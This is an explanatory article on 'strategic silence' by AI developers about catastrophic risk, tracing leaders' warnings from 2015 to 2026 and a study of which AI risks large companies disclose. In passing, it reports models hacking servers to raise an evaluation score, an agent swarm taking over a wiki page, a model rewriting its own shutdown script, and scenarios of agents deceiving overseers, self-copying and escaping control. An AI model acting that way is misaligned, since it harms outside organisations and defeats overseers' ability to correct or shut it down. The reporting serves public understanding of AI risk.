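# Strategic silence by AI developers about catastrophic risk

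## Catastrophic risk and what AI developers have said about it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a loss of human control over those systems. Several leaders of the companies building the most capable AI have said publicly that this risk is real and could extend to human extinction. The same companies say much less about how a catastrophe would happen, how likely it is, and what part their own products might play. Strategic silence is a company's choice not to address such a question because answering would harm its interests.

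### Kinds of catastrophe

Most scenarios under discussion involve people misusing AI, people losing control of AI systems, or AI speeding up AI research.

Misuse is when people do harm with AI's help. In the catastrophic case, they use it to make a disease that kills most of the world's population. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of critical infrastructure as harms that AI could make much easier to carry out. Some of this has begun on a small scale. In 2025 the developer Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and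 research that could have led to biological weapons.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. AI companies now sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. An agent "goes rogue" when it takes actions beyond its assigned task. The fear is that a very capable agent could deceive its overseers, copy itself to other machines and resist being shut down. Alignment is researchers' term for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

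AI that does AI research is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to solve the other problems. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how this could lead to loss of control. Today's models are only rarely misaligned, but if models build their successors, those faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people can no longer correct them. The paper also allows that models could instead become good enough at research to solve alignment themselves, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot.

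People in the field often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but that is a wider category than extinction. Axios cautions that people inside a lab may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain.

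### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba compete with them.

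### Statements from 2015 to 2025

Altman's first well-known warning came before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Earlier that year, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

Altman's post described how a program could wipe people out without any hostility, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function" to optimize, and a capable enough program might take resources that humans now use, since most goals could make use of them. It might also come to pursue its own survival without being asked to, because survival would help with many different goals. Altman added that programs often achieve their fitness function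 in ways nobody predicted, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical". He had no strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred, and he allowed that surviving it might not be possible. In a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he discussed regulation and observed that people had said much more about the danger than about how to address it.

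In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known collective warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories call for the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it as chief executives of their companies. So did Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Microsoft's signatories included its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed.

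The sentence contains no mechanism, probability or date. The center kept it short because it thought people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. OpenAI was somewhat more specific about remedies. Since 2023 it has called for an international authority modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, with power to limit the "rate of growth in AI capability", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

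By 2025 Altman was writing in a milder tone. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on June 10, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had warned ten years earlier that things could get out of control very quickly at such a point, but now he found it "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported a heated argument on social media over whether AI had begun to improve itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when the default was the reverse. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the essay's thesis to be that AI is "all upside".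 Mowshowitz's and Ars Technica's readings are both hostile, and Altman did not speak for the industry. Amodei gave his figure of 25% in the same year.

### Statements in 2026

In January, Amodei (2026) set out the risks at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described humanity as entering a "rite of passage" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. He rejected "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He blamed sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted that he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, meaning machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that could build things on their own, including biological agents and weapons systems.

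Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, with previously unreported figures about its own work. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic described three possible futures: progress might stall, which it thought unlikely; AI might automate most of the development work while people kept setting the direction, which it thought the evidence pointed to; or AI systems might build their own successors. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It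 thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would only change who was in the lead.

OpenAI published its counterpart, *Built for broad benefit*, on June 8. In it, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They wrote that powerful systems must remain under human control and that automating everything would be dangerous, and they wanted an international organization able to slow frontier development when needed. They did not describe how control might fail. The first company goal they listed was an automated AI researcher. The Star reported that OpenAI had predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028, but Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by then AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with its human researchers.

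Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released new flagship models and confidentially filed for initial public offerings within the same fortnight. In another essay that June, Amodei complained about how slow lawmaking is. He wrote that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses.

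In July, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, one of them unreleased, had hacked into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which makes the incidents weaker evidence about models in ordinary use. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to harden its defences.

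On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

The two most vocal companies then took different positions for a few weeks. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its model work after finding that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

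The starkest warnings so far came in September. Willison (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, but that racing ahead "at all costs" is absurd given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarized a scenario from a personal essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble autonomous corporations.

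The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, endorsed. Days later, on September 12, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He also warned that in six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reported that Anthropic had committed itself to the first step of a three-part plan, whatever others did. Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic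 CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026). The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) was critical in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, pointing to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The session came amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and slip beyond human control, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, as reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing.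 The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.

Amodei also told the council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. Both men said their companies would slow the release of new models if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models within the previous week.

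In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued against treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong. This is consistent with his earlier 25% estimate, but it shifts attention from the odds to the companies' conduct.

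### General warnings and missing particulars

The heads of two leading AI developers tell governments that AI could endanger everyone. Their critics say the companies still avoid specifics. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk was once again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

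The complaint fits some statements better than others. Amodei gave a mechanism and a date for his swarm, and OpenAI named Astra. The 2023 sentence and Altman's remark about losing control of the future have no such detail. At the Security Council, Altman asked for "accurate and speedy" reporting of AI incidents. About two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

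## What counts as strategic silence

A company is strategically silent about a catastrophic risk when four conditions hold:

- it has a relevant belief or finding about a specific risk scenario, meaning a stated path from its systems to a catastrophe;
- it had an occasion to speak;
- it did not address the scenario;
- it held back because it expected that speaking would harm its own interests.

Outsiders can usually check whether a company had an occasion to speak and whether it spoke, but they have much more trouble finding out what it believed and why it stayed silent. For example, OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki page, but whether that silence was strategic depends on who at OpenAI knew about the takeover and why they said nothing.

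Strategic silence requires a belief or finding, so it excludes companies that know nothing about a scenario and companies that sincerely think it impossible. A test result counts as a finding even if the company considers it unimportant, because other people might judge it differently. The belief also has to be about the specific question on which the company is silent. A chief executive may be sure that a risk is real but have no idea how likely it is, and so have no probability to disclose.

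The definition requires an occasion because no company can say everything it thinks. We learn very little when an advertisement for a chatbot leaves out biological weapons. An omission is much more informative in an answer to a legislator's direct question, a legally required disclosure or a long essay on AI risk. A television interview about new products is somewhere in between.

A company that responds to questions about a catastrophic scenario with a false, weak or unwelcome answer may deserve criticism for that answer, but it has not been silent.

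The motive condition excludes silence due to forgetfulness or lack of time, and secrecy that protects the public. The developer must expect disclosure to harm the company itself, for example through a lawsuit, a lost investor, a new regulation or an embarrassing headline. A developer that withholds instructions for making a pathogen doesn't meet the condition, because the harm it expects from publishing them would fall on other people.

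A claim that a company is silent should also say who is silent and to which audience, because a company's leaders may discuss risks that its corporate communications omit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how seven developers talk about extreme risks. It found that xAI published nothing about them, although its founder, Elon Musk, has raised them since 2014. Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed them in interviews, but its corporate communications rarely did, and the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu signed a scientists' statement that AI may pose existential risks "within our lifetimes", but Zhipu's corporate communications did not mention the possibility. The institute has a stake in the subject, but its comparison rests mostly on public quotations that anyone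 can check. A founder's remark on a podcast does not commit the company, and it reaches different people than a product page or a securities filing does.

### Origin of the term

Management researchers have used the term for companies that keep quiet about good news. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that lead on environmental and social performance. They searched the members' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for any mention of membership. The share of members that publicized it rose from 15% to 78%. Companies with a recent oil spill, environmental lawsuit or similar embarrassment were less likely to mention their membership.

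Carlos and Lewis called the motive hypocrisy avoidance. A company that advertises a green credential while fighting an environmental lawsuit risks being told the credential is a sham, so it may decide that the good publicity is not worth the risk. On the LSE business blog, they gave the example of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, which belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years. It reported its membership every year except during a two-year period when it faced a lawsuit over plans to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

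This is useful evidence about motive because the credential stayed the same while the company's willingness to mention it changed. But lawyers often tell clients to say less about anything connected with a lawsuit, so the evidence isn't conclusive, and the two quiet years could reflect legal caution more than fear of looking hypocritical. Researchers can apply the same method to AI developers without access to internal documents, by looking for a company whose knowledge stayed constant while its openness varied with how much speaking could hurt it.

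The Oxford Review's *Strategic Silence* defines the term more broadly, to include any news, good or bad, that an organization leaves out on purpose rather than through error or administrative oversight. The bad news might be an accident or a spill. Discussions of AI risk need this broader sense.

Hypocrisy avoidance could also discourage warnings. A chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone but keeps building it has to explain why, and a more specific warning makes this harder to explain. The events of 2026 do not fit this theory very well. Amodei praised Anthropic's safety record at the UN Security Council about two months after the company disclosed its models' hacks. If developers behaved like the companies in the index, Anthropic would have said less about that record after the disclosure.

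Carlos and Lewis also warned activists that if they punish companies for speaking about their good practices, fewer will speak and the practices will spread more slowly. Critics of AI developers could make the same mistake by treating every frank warning as proof of bad faith.

Silence would gain a company little if its audience assumed the worst about missing information. *Mind The (Information) Gap* reports six experiments in which consumers failed to distinguish information that marketers had deliberately left out from information missing for other reasons. Even when consumers noticed a deliberate omission, they guessed generously about the missing information. Legislators and investors have more practice than shoppers at asking what is missing, so the effect may be weaker on them.

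### Six levels of detail

Whether a company has addressed a scenario depends on how much detail one expects. A statement about catastrophic risk can answer up to six questions.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023 |
| Mechanism | How would it happen? | Altman's 2015 account of a program that takes resources people need |
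| Own models | Could the company's own systems cause it? | OpenAI's finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks |
| Probability | How likely is it? | Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Plan | What would the company do about it? | Anthropic's three-part plan of September 2026 |
| Stopping condition | What would make the company stop? | Anthropic's expectation that it would pause if its rivals verifiably did |

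A company can speak openly about catastrophic risk while staying silent about when it would stop. At the Security Council, Altman and Amodei promised to slow releases if they saw a threat. This promise is close to a stopping condition, but it isn't one because it includes no test result or event that would count as a threat.

Companies do not have to work through the levels in order. Amodei's 25% is a probability that doesn't specify a mechanism and covers what every developer might do, so readers can infer little from it about Claude. Companies usually risk the most by stating plans and stopping conditions, because anyone can check later whether the company kept to them.

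The levels help explain why people who have read the same documents disagree about whether OpenAI is silent. Its defenders cite the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The framework defines catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, and one of its scorecards mentions millions of deaths. Critics reply that it contains little that anyone could quantify and relies on ratings such as "medium" and "high". Both sides are right, because OpenAI named the risks and described a procedure for handling them, but its ratings don't measure how probable a catastrophe is.

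### Related kinds of behaviour

Vagueness overlaps with silence. A vague statement mentions a risk but makes no claim that could turn out to be false. The most common kind is the generic acknowledgement, in which a company says that a risk exists but is silent about its mechanism, its probability, any plan to address it and any connection to the company's own products.

A company can be silent by changing the subject, which means using the occasion to answer a different question. At a summit on AI in Paris in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". In a CBS interview two years earlier, he had named humanity losing control of the technology as the downside. He could therefore have mentioned a more serious risk in Paris, although a speech gives a weaker reason to do so than a direct question does.

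Denial counts as speech rather than silence, because someone who says that a scenario is impossible has addressed it, even if they are wrong. In doubt manufacturing, a company publicly disputes evidence that it privately accepts, as tobacco and oil companies did for decades. A sincere sceptic and a manufacturer of doubt may use the same words, so telling them apart usually requires internal records.

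Deliberate ignorance is a decision not to find out. A developer that never tests whether its model can copy itself to another machine has no result to hide, but it may have skipped the test for the same reasons it would have hidden the result. A law that requires companies to publish their findings doesn't prevent this unless it also requires them to run the tests.

### Reasons that involve no strategy

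The simplest innocent reason for saying little about a risk is not believing in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. He saw no reason to fear superintelligence before anyone had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was open about misuse but dismissive of loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, he thought concern about biological weapons made "a lot of sense" and worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. He described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on the risks it could already see.

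A sincere disbeliever should say the same thing in private as in public and not change position whenever the company's interests change. Zuckerberg does fairly well on this test. In 2016, long before ChatGPT, he said that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. But Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. He could have disbelieved in the risk and also had a business reason to want others to stop talking about it. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially if they showed Meta preparing for a scenario that its leaders dismissed. Disbelief in 2024 cannot account for everything Meta says or leaves out now, since its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement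 in July 2026.

Real uncertainty is a good reason not to give a probability, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. But people who are uncertain can say so, give a wide range and explain what evidence would narrow it. They should also be uncertain about the benefits. If a company confidently predicts new medicines and economic growth from its future models but says that their dangers are too hard to forecast, uncertainty is probably not the only reason for its silence about the dangers.

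Some details would help attackers, such as an exact explanation of how a model could help someone make a pathogen. That risk justifies silence about some mechanisms and some test results. It rarely justifies silence about a probability, a plan or a stopping condition, which would not help anyone make a pathogen. A company can disclose a danger while withholding the details, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it publicly acknowledged that its models might help skilled people create biological weapons but did not explain how. A developer that withholds details for security reasons should be willing to share them privately with governments and trusted outside testers. If it refuses, security is a less convincing explanation for its silence.

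A company may also stay silent because it thinks a critic does not deserve a reply. A developer that answered every accusation on social media would have time for little else. But if the company still ignores the argument when a more respected person makes it, its opinion of the first critic was not the reason. Replying to weak objections while skipping strong ones is also suspicious.

### Altman's answer about jobs

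On May 16, 2023, Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to a rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

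Altman talked only about jobs. He said that AI would affect them significantly but that the effect was very difficult to predict. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over it. He thought it would automate some jobs away and create much better ones. His uncertainty was selective, since he was "very optimistic" about an outcome he had called very difficult to predict.

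After Montgomery and Marcus had also answered the question about jobs, Marcus added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the size of the risks. Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. The "quite wrong" remark, which made the headline of CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), is a generic acknowledgement of risk.

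Altman was more specific later in the hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model could replicate itself and escape "into the wild". He offered to send Kennedy's office a longer list. His answer described part of a mechanism and a condition for holding a model back, neither of which he had mentioned to Blumenthal about an hour or two earlier.

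Altman clearly had a relevant belief. He had written about it in 2015, and KTVZ reported that he signed the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing. He could hardly have had a better occasion to state it, but his first answer did not address the scenario. His motive is much less clear. An extinction warning from the maker of ChatGPT, given under oath, might have alarmed customers and legislators. But Altman was asking the senators for a licensing agency, and fear would have helped him get one. Blumenthal had also asked two questions at once and suggested an answer to the harder one. If Altman had wanted to hide his fear of extinction, it would have been odd to sign a public statement about it that same month. He certainly changed the subject, but the case for strategic silence is weak without evidence of his motive, such as his preparation notes.

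### Tim Cook and DeepSeek

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, gave an interview to *Good Morning America* in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Saul transcribed part of it in *Tim Cook was asked about extinction risks from AI*. Asked about his concerns, Cook mentioned bias, misinformation and "maybe worse in some cases". The interviewer then brought up the leaders who had used the word "extinction". Cook replied that AI needed regulation and guardrails, but regulators would struggle to keep up and companies would have to regulate themselves as well. Fortune (2023) also reported his view on self-regulation.

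Cook did not say whether he thought extinction was possible. He had an opportunity to, although in Saul's transcript the interviewer made a statement rather than asking him a question. But there is no sign that he had a view to conceal. Unlike Altman, he had not written about extinction, and Apple was not competing to build the most capable models. His answer looks like a polite way to avoid an awkward topic, and calling it strategic silence would require evidence that he or Apple privately took the risk seriously.

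The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its cheap and capable R1 model set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices. That July, the Future of Life Institute found that neither the company nor its leaders discussed extreme risks. A government restriction on talking to the media is an obvious possible reason. In February, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn had reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, but the report relied on one unnamed person familiar with official thinking. It also said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had not spoken to any media since July 2024, months before the company became famous. A former employer called him "low-key and introverted".

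A company that obeys such an order does expect speaking to harm it, but it has little choice, so it makes more sense to say that the government has taken away its occasion to speak. However, the order as reported covered only the media, and DeepSeek could still publish technical papers and post on its own website. DeepSeek also didn't avoid gloomy subjects altogether. TechCentral reported that one of its senior researchers, Chen Deli, told a government-organized conference in November 2025 that AI could take over the rest of human work in 10 to 20 years. Chen spoke about jobs and social upheaval, and said that technology companies would need to act as a "defender".

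Liang had other reasons to be careful about what he said. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the company suspended a funding round in July after posts revealed his comments about its reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag in AI. The leak had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it showed that his remarks could disrupt the company's fundraising.

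DeepSeek is no longer a good example of a silent company. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy that names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its main areas of risk. The policy also sorts the company's unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek gives away its models' weights, the files that let anyone run them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that the policy restricts this for some future models. A model that DeepSeek approves for its own online service will need separate approval before people can download it.

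ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) noted that the policy came about a week after Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, published a test of one of DeepSeek's models. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The timing suggests that outside findings may have prompted DeepSeek to speak, but a 12-page policy probably took longer than a week to write. The policy covers DeepSeek's own models and sets a condition for withholding one from download, not for stopping development.

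### Whether leaders owe their critics a debate

AI developers have a harder time justifying silence toward their critics than most companies do, because several of their leaders say the technology could kill everyone. Some critics argue that the people getting rich by building it should, at least once, publicly debate a serious opponent about why they are building it and whether it will turn out well. Proposed opponents include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to write about the alignment problem. The critics see such a debate as minimal accountability for people whose decisions put billions of others at risk.

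Others reply that it does not matter who answers an argument. If a critic says a technical obstacle makes safe AI impossible, and a researcher shows how to overcome it, a chief executive's endorsement adds nothing. Google DeepMind's alignment team has responded to Yudkowsky's arguments in writing, and Anthropic has set up a team to look for weaknesses in its own alignment methods. People on this side also point out that the leaders and their families would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. They think this is a much stronger incentive to be careful than a debate, after which a chief executive could go back to work.

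The critics doubt that personal danger is enough. They say politicians brought in bad policies during the COVID-19 pandemic even though their own families and friends had to live with the results. People can talk themselves into a dangerous project if it offers enough money or glory, and avoiding their strongest opponents makes this easier. The critics also doubt that a few researchers writing on a forum can speak for a company.

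A researcher can answer a technical objection as well as a chief executive can, and probably better. But only a company's leaders can commit it to a plan or tell the public when it would stop, and they can do so without taking part in a debate. Amodei's 2026 essays partly do this, since he set out Anthropic's position at length and under his own name. They do not fully meet the critics' demand, because in an essay he could choose which objections to answer.

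## How often companies name specific risks

When large companies discuss the risks of AI, they mostly mention discrimination, cyberattacks, fraud and leaks of personal data. They rarely mention AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, and almost never the danger of racing to build them. The best evidence is a count covering 200 large companies, but it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. A study of American securities filings and a comparison of nine AI developers fill some of the gap.

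### The largest listed companies

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies as of December 2025, along with a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, as well as sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies. They checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. The list of risks came from a catalogue that combined 74 earlier ones.

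A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized anywhere in these documents that the risk existed or was relevant. It did not have to explain how the harm would happen, how likely it was or what anyone should do about it. This is the lowest of the six levels of detail, and 32% of the 100 largest companies did not acknowledge any of the risks. On average, the 100 companies acknowledged about three of the 24 risks. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

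Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement takes judgement. A language model first sorted 7,085 passages, and human reviewers then checked the result for each company and each risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model generally agreed with human coders better than the coders agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human coders scored only between 0.43 and 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Small differences between risks therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one between the 41 companies that acknowledged discrimination and the 2 that acknowledged misalignment.

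The researchers compared these counts with a companion study in which 272 AI risk experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against it. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table gives results for nine of the risks.

| Risk | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Companies acknowledging it, of the 100 largest | Of the 13 general-purpose developers among them |
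|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| False information | 52% | 16 | 6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35 | 8 |
| Power centralization | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26 | 9 |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41 | 11 |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29 | 6 |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm, such as the ability to deceive people, develop weapons or copy itself. Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states will race to build AI at the expense of safety. Power centralization is the risk that advanced AI will concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it.

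The experts thought discrimination and misalignment were about equally likely to do severe harm, but companies acknowledged discrimination about twenty times as often as misalignment. AI risk specialists may well rate such risks higher than other people would, but that alone would not explain why companies treat these two so differently.

The 13 general-purpose developers, which build models for many uses, acknowledged about eight risks each, far more than other companies. They were the only companies in the top 100 to mention dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The experts had held general-purpose developers more responsible for these two risks than for any other, but 11 of the 13 did not mention misalignment.

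This group is small and mixed. Only three of its members work in AI mainly as builders of general-purpose models: Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Alibaba. The others include Apple, Samsung, the chipmaker Nvidia and the phone network China Mobile. A phone network has less reason than Google to discuss misalignment in its corporate documents, so 2 in 13 probably understates how often leading developers mention it.

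The figure for weapons and cyberattacks probably overstates how often companies mention catastrophic misuse. The category includes both malware and biological weapons, so a bank worried about AI-written malware on its computers counts the same as a developer worried about a pandemic.

Saeri and colleagues also tested whether companies mention the most severe risks more often. They used Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relationship. For severity and acknowledgement it was −0.16, with a 95% interval of −0.54 to 0.28. The researchers described the two as uncorrelated, but the interval is wide because they compared only 23 risks, after dropping one for poor data. The result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong tendency to leave out the worst risks to a weak tendency to mention them more. It makes it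 unlikely that companies' disclosures closely follow the experts' priorities, but it does not show that companies avoid the worst risks.

Companies paid more attention to risks that threatened their own industry. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each additional point was associated with a 7.4 percentage point higher chance that a company in the top 100 acknowledged the risk. About half of the largest financial companies, for instance, mentioned fraud. But companies in sectors the experts considered "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

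The count excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because the researchers chose companies by stock market value, and none of the three was publicly traded. Their absence especially affects the result for competitive dynamics, which only one of the 200 companies acknowledged. Later in 2026, Amodei and Pachocki both warned about racing, so a new count that included their companies would probably look different. Still, none of the largest companies in the count acknowledged competitive dynamics, and those include Alphabet and Meta, which are also frontier developers.

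The researchers also left out most interviews, as well as model cards, the reports developers publish about individual models. A developer that discussed deception only in a model card would have received no credit for it. They did nearly all their searching by mid-February 2026, before most of that year's warnings. In June they invited companies to correct the record, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

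### Annual filings in the United States

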